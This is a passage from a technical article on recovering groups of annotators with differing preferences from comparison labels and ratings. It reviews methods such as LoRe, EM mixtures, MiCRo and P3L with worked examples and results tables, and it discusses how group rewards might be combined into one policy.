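Memory can make disagreement look more stable than it is. Saravanan and colleagues assume that repeated answers are independent given the annotator's type. If half of the annotators in the uniform population remembered and repeated their first answer, the covariance would be 0.48 instead of 0, which is half its value in the split population. Waiting a long time before repeating the question and reversing the order both help, although opinions can change in the meantime. Shirali and colleagues' method avoids the problem by using different questions, but the network then has to extrapolate to the case where both questions are the same.

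Annotators can also disagree consistently because they interpret the criteria differently, rather than because their values differ. Someone who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give consistent answers, so their disagreement with other annotators will persist when items are repeated. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend examining how annotators interpret the criteria, because consistency checks alone cannot detect these differences in interpretation.

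Finally, D is a variance, so it does not determine the number of groups. The two groups who compare the blunt answer with the response that everybody scores 3 have the same μ and D as a population of three groups, in which 26.5% always choose the blunt answer, 13.8% never do and 59.7% choose at random. Every combination of two answers therefore has the same probability in both populations, and no number of annotators who answer twice could distinguish them. If each person answered four times, 26.9% of the first population and 30.2% of the second would choose the blunt answer every time.

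### Three choices from each person

An analyst can use each person's answers to different questions instead of asking the same question four times, which is hardly practical. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (Kops, Manzini and colleagues, 2026) examines when an analyst can recover types from several choices by each member of a population. It proves that three choices per person can be enough to determine both the types' shares and how often each type chooses each option, while two are not.

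With two groups and comparison labels, two comparisons provide too few equations to determine the group shares and choice probabilities. Two comparisons have four possible combinations of answers, whose probabilities add up to 1, so the data provide three independent numbers. The five unknowns are one group's share and two choice probabilities for each group. Three comparisons have eight combinations and provide seven numbers for seven unknowns. Matching the count does not guarantee a unique solution, so the proof uses a theorem by Kruskal about decomposing multidimensional tables.

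In general, the result requires enough options in each choice. If every group has some chance of choosing every response, the sufficient condition for K groups is

v₁ + v₂ + v₃ ≥ 2K + 2,

where vⱼ is the number of responses on offer in choice j, or K if that is smaller. Three pairwise comparisons satisfy it for two groups, since 2 + 2 + 2 = 6. For three groups the sum must be at least 8, which three choices among three responses would provide.

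The solution is unique for almost all populations, apart from which group gets which name. One exception is when both groups answer one of the three comparisons the same way, because that comparison then does not help separate them. Unlike the results for anonymous pairs, this result does not require five responses to one prompt or exactly logistic noise.

The analysis requires the number of groups to be known and their shares to stay the same across the three choices. A person's choices must also be independent given the group, which rules out questions that are too similar. Someone who misreads one medical prompt will probably misread a nearly identical one, and the analysis could mistake people who share that misreading for a separate group.

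## Which methods recover groups, and from what data?

Three choices per person can identify the groups, but a developer still needs a method for finding them. Most practical methods fit several reward functions to comparison labels instead of looking for peaks in ratings. They differ mainly in how much information they need about who gave each label.

### A reward function for every annotator

A developer who knows which annotator gave each label can fit a separate reward function to each person. One person's labels are usually too few for that, so the model has to share most of its parameters across people. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, build everyone's reward from B shared functions:

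rᵢ(x, y) = wᵢ₁ R₁(x, y) + … + wᵢ_B R_B(x, y).

Annotator i's weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Training has three steps:

1. An existing reward model converts each prompt and response into 4,096 numbers, which stay fixed.
2. A linear layer with B outputs and all the annotators' weights are fitted together, using the Bradley-Terry loss on each annotator's own comparisons.
3. For a new annotator, the layer stays fixed and only the B weights are fitted.

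The table gives accuracy for new annotators and includes two rival methods that also use annotator identity. Variational preference learning (VPL) trains an encoder that turns a person's labeled comparisons into a hidden code, and the reward model takes that code as an extra input. PAL gives each person an ideal point, blended from several prototype points, and scores a response by its distance from that point.

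| Data | Labels per new annotator | Single Bradley-Terry | VPL | PAL | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, ten distinct types | 9 | 86.4% | 86.5% | 86.5% | 93.3% |
| Simulated, more blended preferences | 9 | 93.1% | 92.8% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Reddit summaries, real people | 50 | 64.3% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 66.7% |
| PRISM chatbot conversations, real people | about 4 | 61.0% | 58.2% | 59.0% | 71.0% |

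The experimenters built the groups into the simulated data. Ten existing reward models scored every response, and each simulated person's reward was a weighted average of the ten scores. When there were ten distinct types of people, nearly all of each person's weight fell on one model. This setup favors LoRe because the simulated rewards have exactly the form LoRe assumes.

Nobody knows what groups exist among the real annotators. The ten-point gain on PRISM is large given about four labels per person. Scoring each person with somebody else's weights would show how much of the gain depends on using that person's own weights.

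LoRe doesn't return groups, and Bose and colleagues present the absence of fixed categories as an advantage. If K groups existed, the weight vectors would cluster around K points, so a developer could look for clusters after training. But with few labels, such clusters can be artifacts. When a person has given only one label, the best fit puts all of that person's weight on the shared function that most favors the chosen response. The weight vectors would therefore cluster at B corners, one for each shared function, even if preferences varied smoothly across the population.

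### Soft assignment and refitting

Expectation-maximization, or EM, estimates groups directly. It assumes K groups, each with its own Bradley-Terry model, and alternates between two steps. The first computes the probability γᵢₖ that annotator i belongs to group k:

γᵢₖ ∝ wₖ · Πⱼ σ(Δₖⱼ).

The product runs over the annotator's labels. Δₖⱼ is group k's reward for the response chosen in label j minus its reward for the rejected one. The second step sets each share wₖ to the average of γᵢₖ and refits each group's reward by minimizing

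−Σᵢ γᵢₖ Σⱼ log σ(Δₖⱼ).

Every annotator contributes to every group's reward, in proportion to the probability of belonging to that group.

Suppose 100 annotators each compare a blunt answer with a neutral one on three prompts. In truth, 60 like bluntness and pick the blunt answer 82% of the time, while the other 40 pick it 18% of the time. The starting guess is two equal groups that pick it 60% and 40% of the time. Under that guess, the likelihood of choosing the blunt answer all three times is 0.6³ = 0.216 in the first group and 0.4³ = 0.064 in the second, so someone who did so has a 0.216/(0.216 + 0.064) = 77% probability of belonging to the first, blunter group.

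| Blunt choices out of three | Annotators | Probability of the blunt group |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33 | 77% |
| 2 | 25 | 60% |
| 1 | 20 | 40% |
| 0 | 22 | 23% |

Averaging these probabilities gives the blunt group a share of 53%. Refitting moves its choice probability from 60% to 71% and the other group's from 40% to 39%. After further cycles, the estimates settle at a share of 59% and choice probabilities of 82% and 19%, close to the true values.

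The result depends on having several labels from each person. If each annotator had judged just one pair, EM would stop after the first cycle, with a share of 51% and choice probabilities of 66% and 46%. Those values reproduce the overall proportion of blunt choices exactly, so no other values could fit the data better. A different starting guess would give different groups that fit equally well.

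EM-DPO, which Chidambaram and colleagues proposed, applies this idea to direct preference optimization. According to Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, it learns the distribution of preference types and a way of responding for each type. In direct preference optimization, a language model's own probabilities play the role of the reward, with

Δₖⱼ = τ · [log(πₖ(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − log(πₖ(y₂)/π₀(y₂))],

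where y₁ is the chosen response and y₂ the rejected one. Refitting then means training one language model πₖ per group on the weighted labels. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares this to replacing an election that has one winner with one that has several. EM cannot get around the limits on what pairwise labels identify, which is why Chidambaram and colleagues recommend choices among three responses.

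The meaning of the hidden variable matters as much as the algorithm. *RE-PO* (2025) also uses EM on preference labels, but its hidden variable is whether a label is correct. If p is the probability that the chosen response is truly better and η is the annotator's reliability, the label has probability

p · η + (1 − p) · (1 − η).

The algorithm estimates how likely each label is to be correct, then sets each annotator's reliability to the average of those probabilities over their labels. If annotators split 60/40 into opposed groups and the fit settled on the majority's ranking, the algorithm would give the minority low reliability and treat their labels as errors, while a model that allows for multiple groups could use the same labels to identify the second group.

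### Two coffee drinkers and no names

Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, recovered the preferences of two simulated annotators without knowing who gave which label. One likes iced coffee and the other likes hot coffee. For each label, the simulation picks one annotator at random, with probabilities of 40% and 60%, and offers that annotator two coffees at random temperatures.

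Each annotator's reward is the logarithm of a normal curve over temperature. On a scale from −10 to 10, the iced-coffee curve is centered at −2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.25, and the hot-coffee curve is centered at 2.5 with a standard deviation of 1. A single reward model trained on the pooled choices favors lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator likes.

The remedy was to train two copies of the model as a mixture, adding a little random noise so they could diverge. The mixture's predicted probability for each choice is a weighted average of the two copies' probabilities. Ordinary gradient training on the labels then recovered both curves.

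This was a favorable case because the annotators compared coffees at many temperatures, which is much more informative than comparing a few responses to one prompt. They also rarely erred on choices that mattered to them. The iced-coffee drinker's reward is 200 lower at the other annotator's favorite temperature than at their own, and the hot-coffee drinker's is 12.5 lower. The two groups in the bluntness example differ by only 3 points.

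The two-part mixture did not separate the annotators in a language experiment. Dumoulin and colleagues built one simulated annotator from a language model trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and another from a model trained on sentences of 30 to 50 tokens. A language model trained on 32,768 comparisons under the assumption of a single annotator produced medium-length sentences much more often than either of those models. The mixture also requires the number of groups in advance, which the team considers an important drawback.

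A further test used one annotator who likes both short and long sentences but not medium ones. Here the ordinary method correctly learned to produce both lengths. A reward function can therefore have two peaks across responses even when it reflects only one person's preferences.

### Mixtures whose weights depend on the prompt

Shen, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *MiCRo*, fit a mixture of Bradley-Terry models to anonymous comparisons and let the weights change with the prompt:

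P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | x) = Σₖ fₖ(x) · σ(rₖ(x, y₁) − rₖ(x, y₂)).

Each rₖ is a linear layer, or "head", on top of the representation from a frozen reward model with 3 billion parameters. A small network called a router outputs the weights fₖ(x). Training maximizes the likelihood of the labels and penalizes the router for relying on one head.

A second stage adapts the router using comparisons that come with a description of what the user wants. It multiplies each head's old weight by pₖ^(1/T) and then rescales the weights. Here pₖ is the probability that head k gave to the observed choice, and T is a constant. With T = 1, this is the soft assignment step of EM. The router then learns to predict the updated weights from the prompt and the description. About 50 of these comparisons per attribute gave most of the improvement.

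In their experiments, Shen and colleagues used response attributes in place of groups of people. They turned each of the HelpSteer2 ratings (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) into comparison labels. They removed pairs on which all attributes agreed and mixed the remaining labels together. They did the same with nine attributes from RPR, a dataset in which each comparison has a stated criterion. The table shows average accuracy across attributes.

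| Method | HelpSteer2 | RPR |
|---|---|---|
| Single Bradley-Terry model | 76.3% | 65.9% |
| Mixture with the same weights for every prompt | 76.0% | 78.4% |
| MiCRo with descriptions of what the user wants | 78.3% | 82.2% |
| Larger model trained on detailed attribute labels | 71.1% | 84.0% |

Without the descriptions, the best head for each attribute averaged 81.1% on HelpSteer2 and 92.1% on RPR, so some heads do specialize. But picking the best one requires knowing the attribute and having test labels for it.

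Prompt-dependent weights make it harder to interpret a head as a group of annotators. Suppose everyone wants blunt answers about code and cautious answers about medicine. MiCRo could fit this with a blunt head that the router selects for code and a cautious head that it selects for medicine, even though all the annotators agree. When annotators get prompts at random, each real group's share is also constant across prompts, but MiCRo does not require its weights to be.

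### What P3L gets from an anonymous crowd

Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, propose a method called P3L for simulated driving and robot tasks. Annotators compare two trajectories, which are records of what an agent saw and did. The anonymous version of P3L works as follows:

1. Train an encoder to represent each trajectory as a list of numbers φ, without using the preference labels.
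2. For every comparison, subtract the rejected trajectory's φ from the chosen one's.
3. Apply principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which these differences vary most, and keep both orientations of each direction.
4. Ask a new user to label some comparisons, and give more weight to the directions that predict those labels well.
5. Add up the weighted directions to get the user's reward function, and train a policy on it.

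The directions are features of trajectories, not groups of people, and the crowd's labels have surprisingly little influence on them. Let dᵢ be the difference between the two trajectories in comparison i, always in the order shown, and let sᵢ be +1 or −1 depending on which one the annotator chose. The analysis uses the covariance of the vectors sᵢdᵢ, which is

(average of dᵢdᵢᵀ) − mmᵀ, where m is the average of sᵢdᵢ.

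The labels drop out of the first term because sᵢ² = 1, so they enter only through m, which is close to zero when two equally large groups want opposite things. In that case, the method would find nearly the same directions if the labels were random, and the personalization would come from the new user's own labels.

Kalra and colleagues simulated one user for each objective in a task, such as driving fast or avoiding collisions. The table gives accuracy on held-out comparisons.

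| Task | Users | Labels from the new user | Single reward model | P3L, anonymous | P3L, with identities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | 3 | 30 | 70.2% | 78.7% | 84.9% |
| Reaching for targets | 4 | 60 | 54.7% | 93.5% | 93.0% |
| Humanoid movement | 5 | 250 | 76.3% | 77.9% | 88.3% |
| Kitchen robot | 4 | 180 | 55.3% | 72.2% | 78.4% |

The team chose the number of directions by trial, using two for the four users in the reaching task and ten for the five users in the humanoid task, so you can't infer the number of groups from it.

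Good predictions also did not guarantee good behavior. In the four-task kitchen, policies trained on the anonymous version's rewards completed the user's preferred task 4.6% of the time, compared with 66.1% when the encoder had used annotator identities. The rate for VPL, which also uses identities, was 10.3%. In some tasks VPL had posterior collapse, where the reward model learns to ignore the hidden code and gives everyone the same reward function.

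### How these methods compare with modal regression

Modal regression needs less information than most of these methods because it works with anonymous ratings and doesn't require the number of groups to be set in advance. However, it cannot show which peaks on different prompts come from the same group.

| Method | Main assumption | Output | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal regression | Groups' ratings form separate peaks | Peaks for each response | Peaks appear or vanish with small changes in bandwidth |
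| LoRe | Everyone's reward is a blend of B shared functions | Weights for each annotator | Another person's weights predict equally well |
| VPL | A hidden code summarizes each annotator | A code for each annotator | Changing the code does not change the reward |
| EM mixture | K groups with logistic noise | Shares, rewards and membership probabilities | Different starting points give different groups with the same fit |
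| MiCRo | K reward functions with weights that depend on the prompt | Heads, and weights for each prompt | Heads follow topics instead of people |
| P3L | Reward is linear in the representation | Directions, and weights for a new user | Shuffling the crowd's labels leaves the directions unchanged |

Only an EM mixture with labels linked to annotators recovers everything in the original question except the number of groups, which the developer has to supply. It also depends more than the other methods on a correct model of how annotators choose, since a wrong noise curve can produce an extra group.

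### Does better prediction show that groups exist?

When a model predicts individuals' preferences better than a single reward function does, that is good evidence that people differ consistently, but weak evidence that they form groups. LoRe improved accuracy for simulated users of ten distinct types, but also for simulated users with more blended preferences.

A mixture model can fit well even when the population has no groups. Suppose people's taste for bluntness is spread evenly between −a and a, which gives it a variance of a²/3. Splitting people at the midpoint creates two groups with averages of −a/2 and a/2. The variance between these artificial groups is a²/4, or 75% of the total. If taste followed a normal curve, the share would be about 64%. In both cases, a two-group model would easily beat a single reward function, and many annotators would fall into the same group again if they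 labeled new prompts.

Finding few annotators between the groups would be better evidence. A developer could fit a K-group mixture and a continuous distribution of preferences to the same data, then compare how well each predicts new labels from the same annotators. The mixture should predict better if annotators within each group have similar preferences.

This test needs many people and many labels from each, but each real dataset in the LoRe experiments has only one of the two. The Reddit data has about 4,000 labeled pairs per annotator, enough to estimate each person's preferences accurately, but only 40 annotators. PRISM has 1,286 people after filtering, but only about seven conversations each on average.

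### One reward function or several?

Researchers also disagree about what to do with the groups they have found. In the mirror-image example, 60% of annotators value the blunt, neutral and cautious answers at 4.5, 3 and 1.5, and the other 40% value them at 1.5, 3 and 4.5. The average rewards are 3.3, 3 and 2.7, so a system that maximizes the average gives everyone the blunt answer.

Shirali and colleagues defend the average when one policy must serve everybody. A single policy may be necessary because the system can't tell which group a user belongs to, or desirable because a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste. They prove that a rule combining the groups' rewards for a response into one score must be affine (a weighted sum plus a constant) if its ranking has to be the same for all rewards consistent with the annotators' choices. They favor weighting people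 equally, since any other weights would need a strong justification.

This is because comparisons don't determine each group's zero point. A rule that scores each response by the reward of its worst-off group gives the blunt answer 1.5 and the neutral one 3, so the neutral answer wins. Adding 3 to all of the second group's rewards changes none of its choices, but the blunt answer now gets 4.5 and the neutral one still gets 3, so the blunt answer wins. Multiplying the groups' rewards, as in Nash social welfare, has the same problem. Adding 3 doesn't change the blunt answer's average lead, which stays at 0.3.

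However, this argument does not rule out every way of protecting the worst-off group. Chidambaram and colleagues also propose MinMax-DPO, which, as Liu, Fang and colleagues describe it, minimizes the largest regret of any group. A group's regret is the gap between the best reward it could get and the reward it does get, so adding a constant to all its rewards leaves its regret unchanged. The theorem does not cover MinMax-DPO, because a response's regret also depends on the other responses. In the example, the blunt and cautious answers each leave one group with a regret of 3, while the neutral answer leaves both with 1.5. MinMax-DPO therefore picks the neutral answer, which spares the minority a large loss but leaves the majority somewhat worse off.

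Both rules still compare the size of one group's loss with another's. Bradley-Terry models scale each group's rewards by how consistently its members choose, so a group that chooses carelessly appears to care less and has less influence. The worst-off rule is also more sensitive to errors in identifying groups. Splitting one group into two leaves the average unchanged if the rewards and shares still add up correctly, but under the worst-off rule, a spurious group with 2% of the annotators and extreme fitted rewards could determine the outcome for everyone.

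Gârbacea argues for personalization instead of a search for one shared answer. A system that knows each user's preferences can give blunt answers to some people and cautious ones to others, which improves service for the minority without making it worse for the majority. Gârbacea adds that personalization respects people's right to set their own preferences, and cites gains of 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark of personalized tasks. Gârbacea concedes that personalization could also create filter bubbles, lock in people's existing values and make manipulation easier, and proposes personalizing only within safety limits that apply to everyone.

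Separate rewards can also feed into a shared decision. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, uses LoRe-style reward functions as a jury that ranks candidate responses and votes on them. The aim is to make the method of combining preferences explicit, so people can inspect and change it. Freedman mainly uses instant-runoff voting because adding a near-copy of a response does not change the outcome. The method works without identifying groups, although the simulated jurors came from planted pairs of groups, such as traditionalists and reformists in the 16th century. In the bluntness example, the 60% majority would win the vote, however strongly the minority objected.

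Even a developer who wants only the average has a reason to fit separate rewards. Shirali and colleagues show that developers can train a language model directly toward the highest average reward if every group labels every pair. But their loss uses only the pairs on which all groups agree, and they prove that no loss with the same guarantee can use the rest. They conclude that developers who also want to learn from the disagreements have to train individual reward models, which takes more resources.
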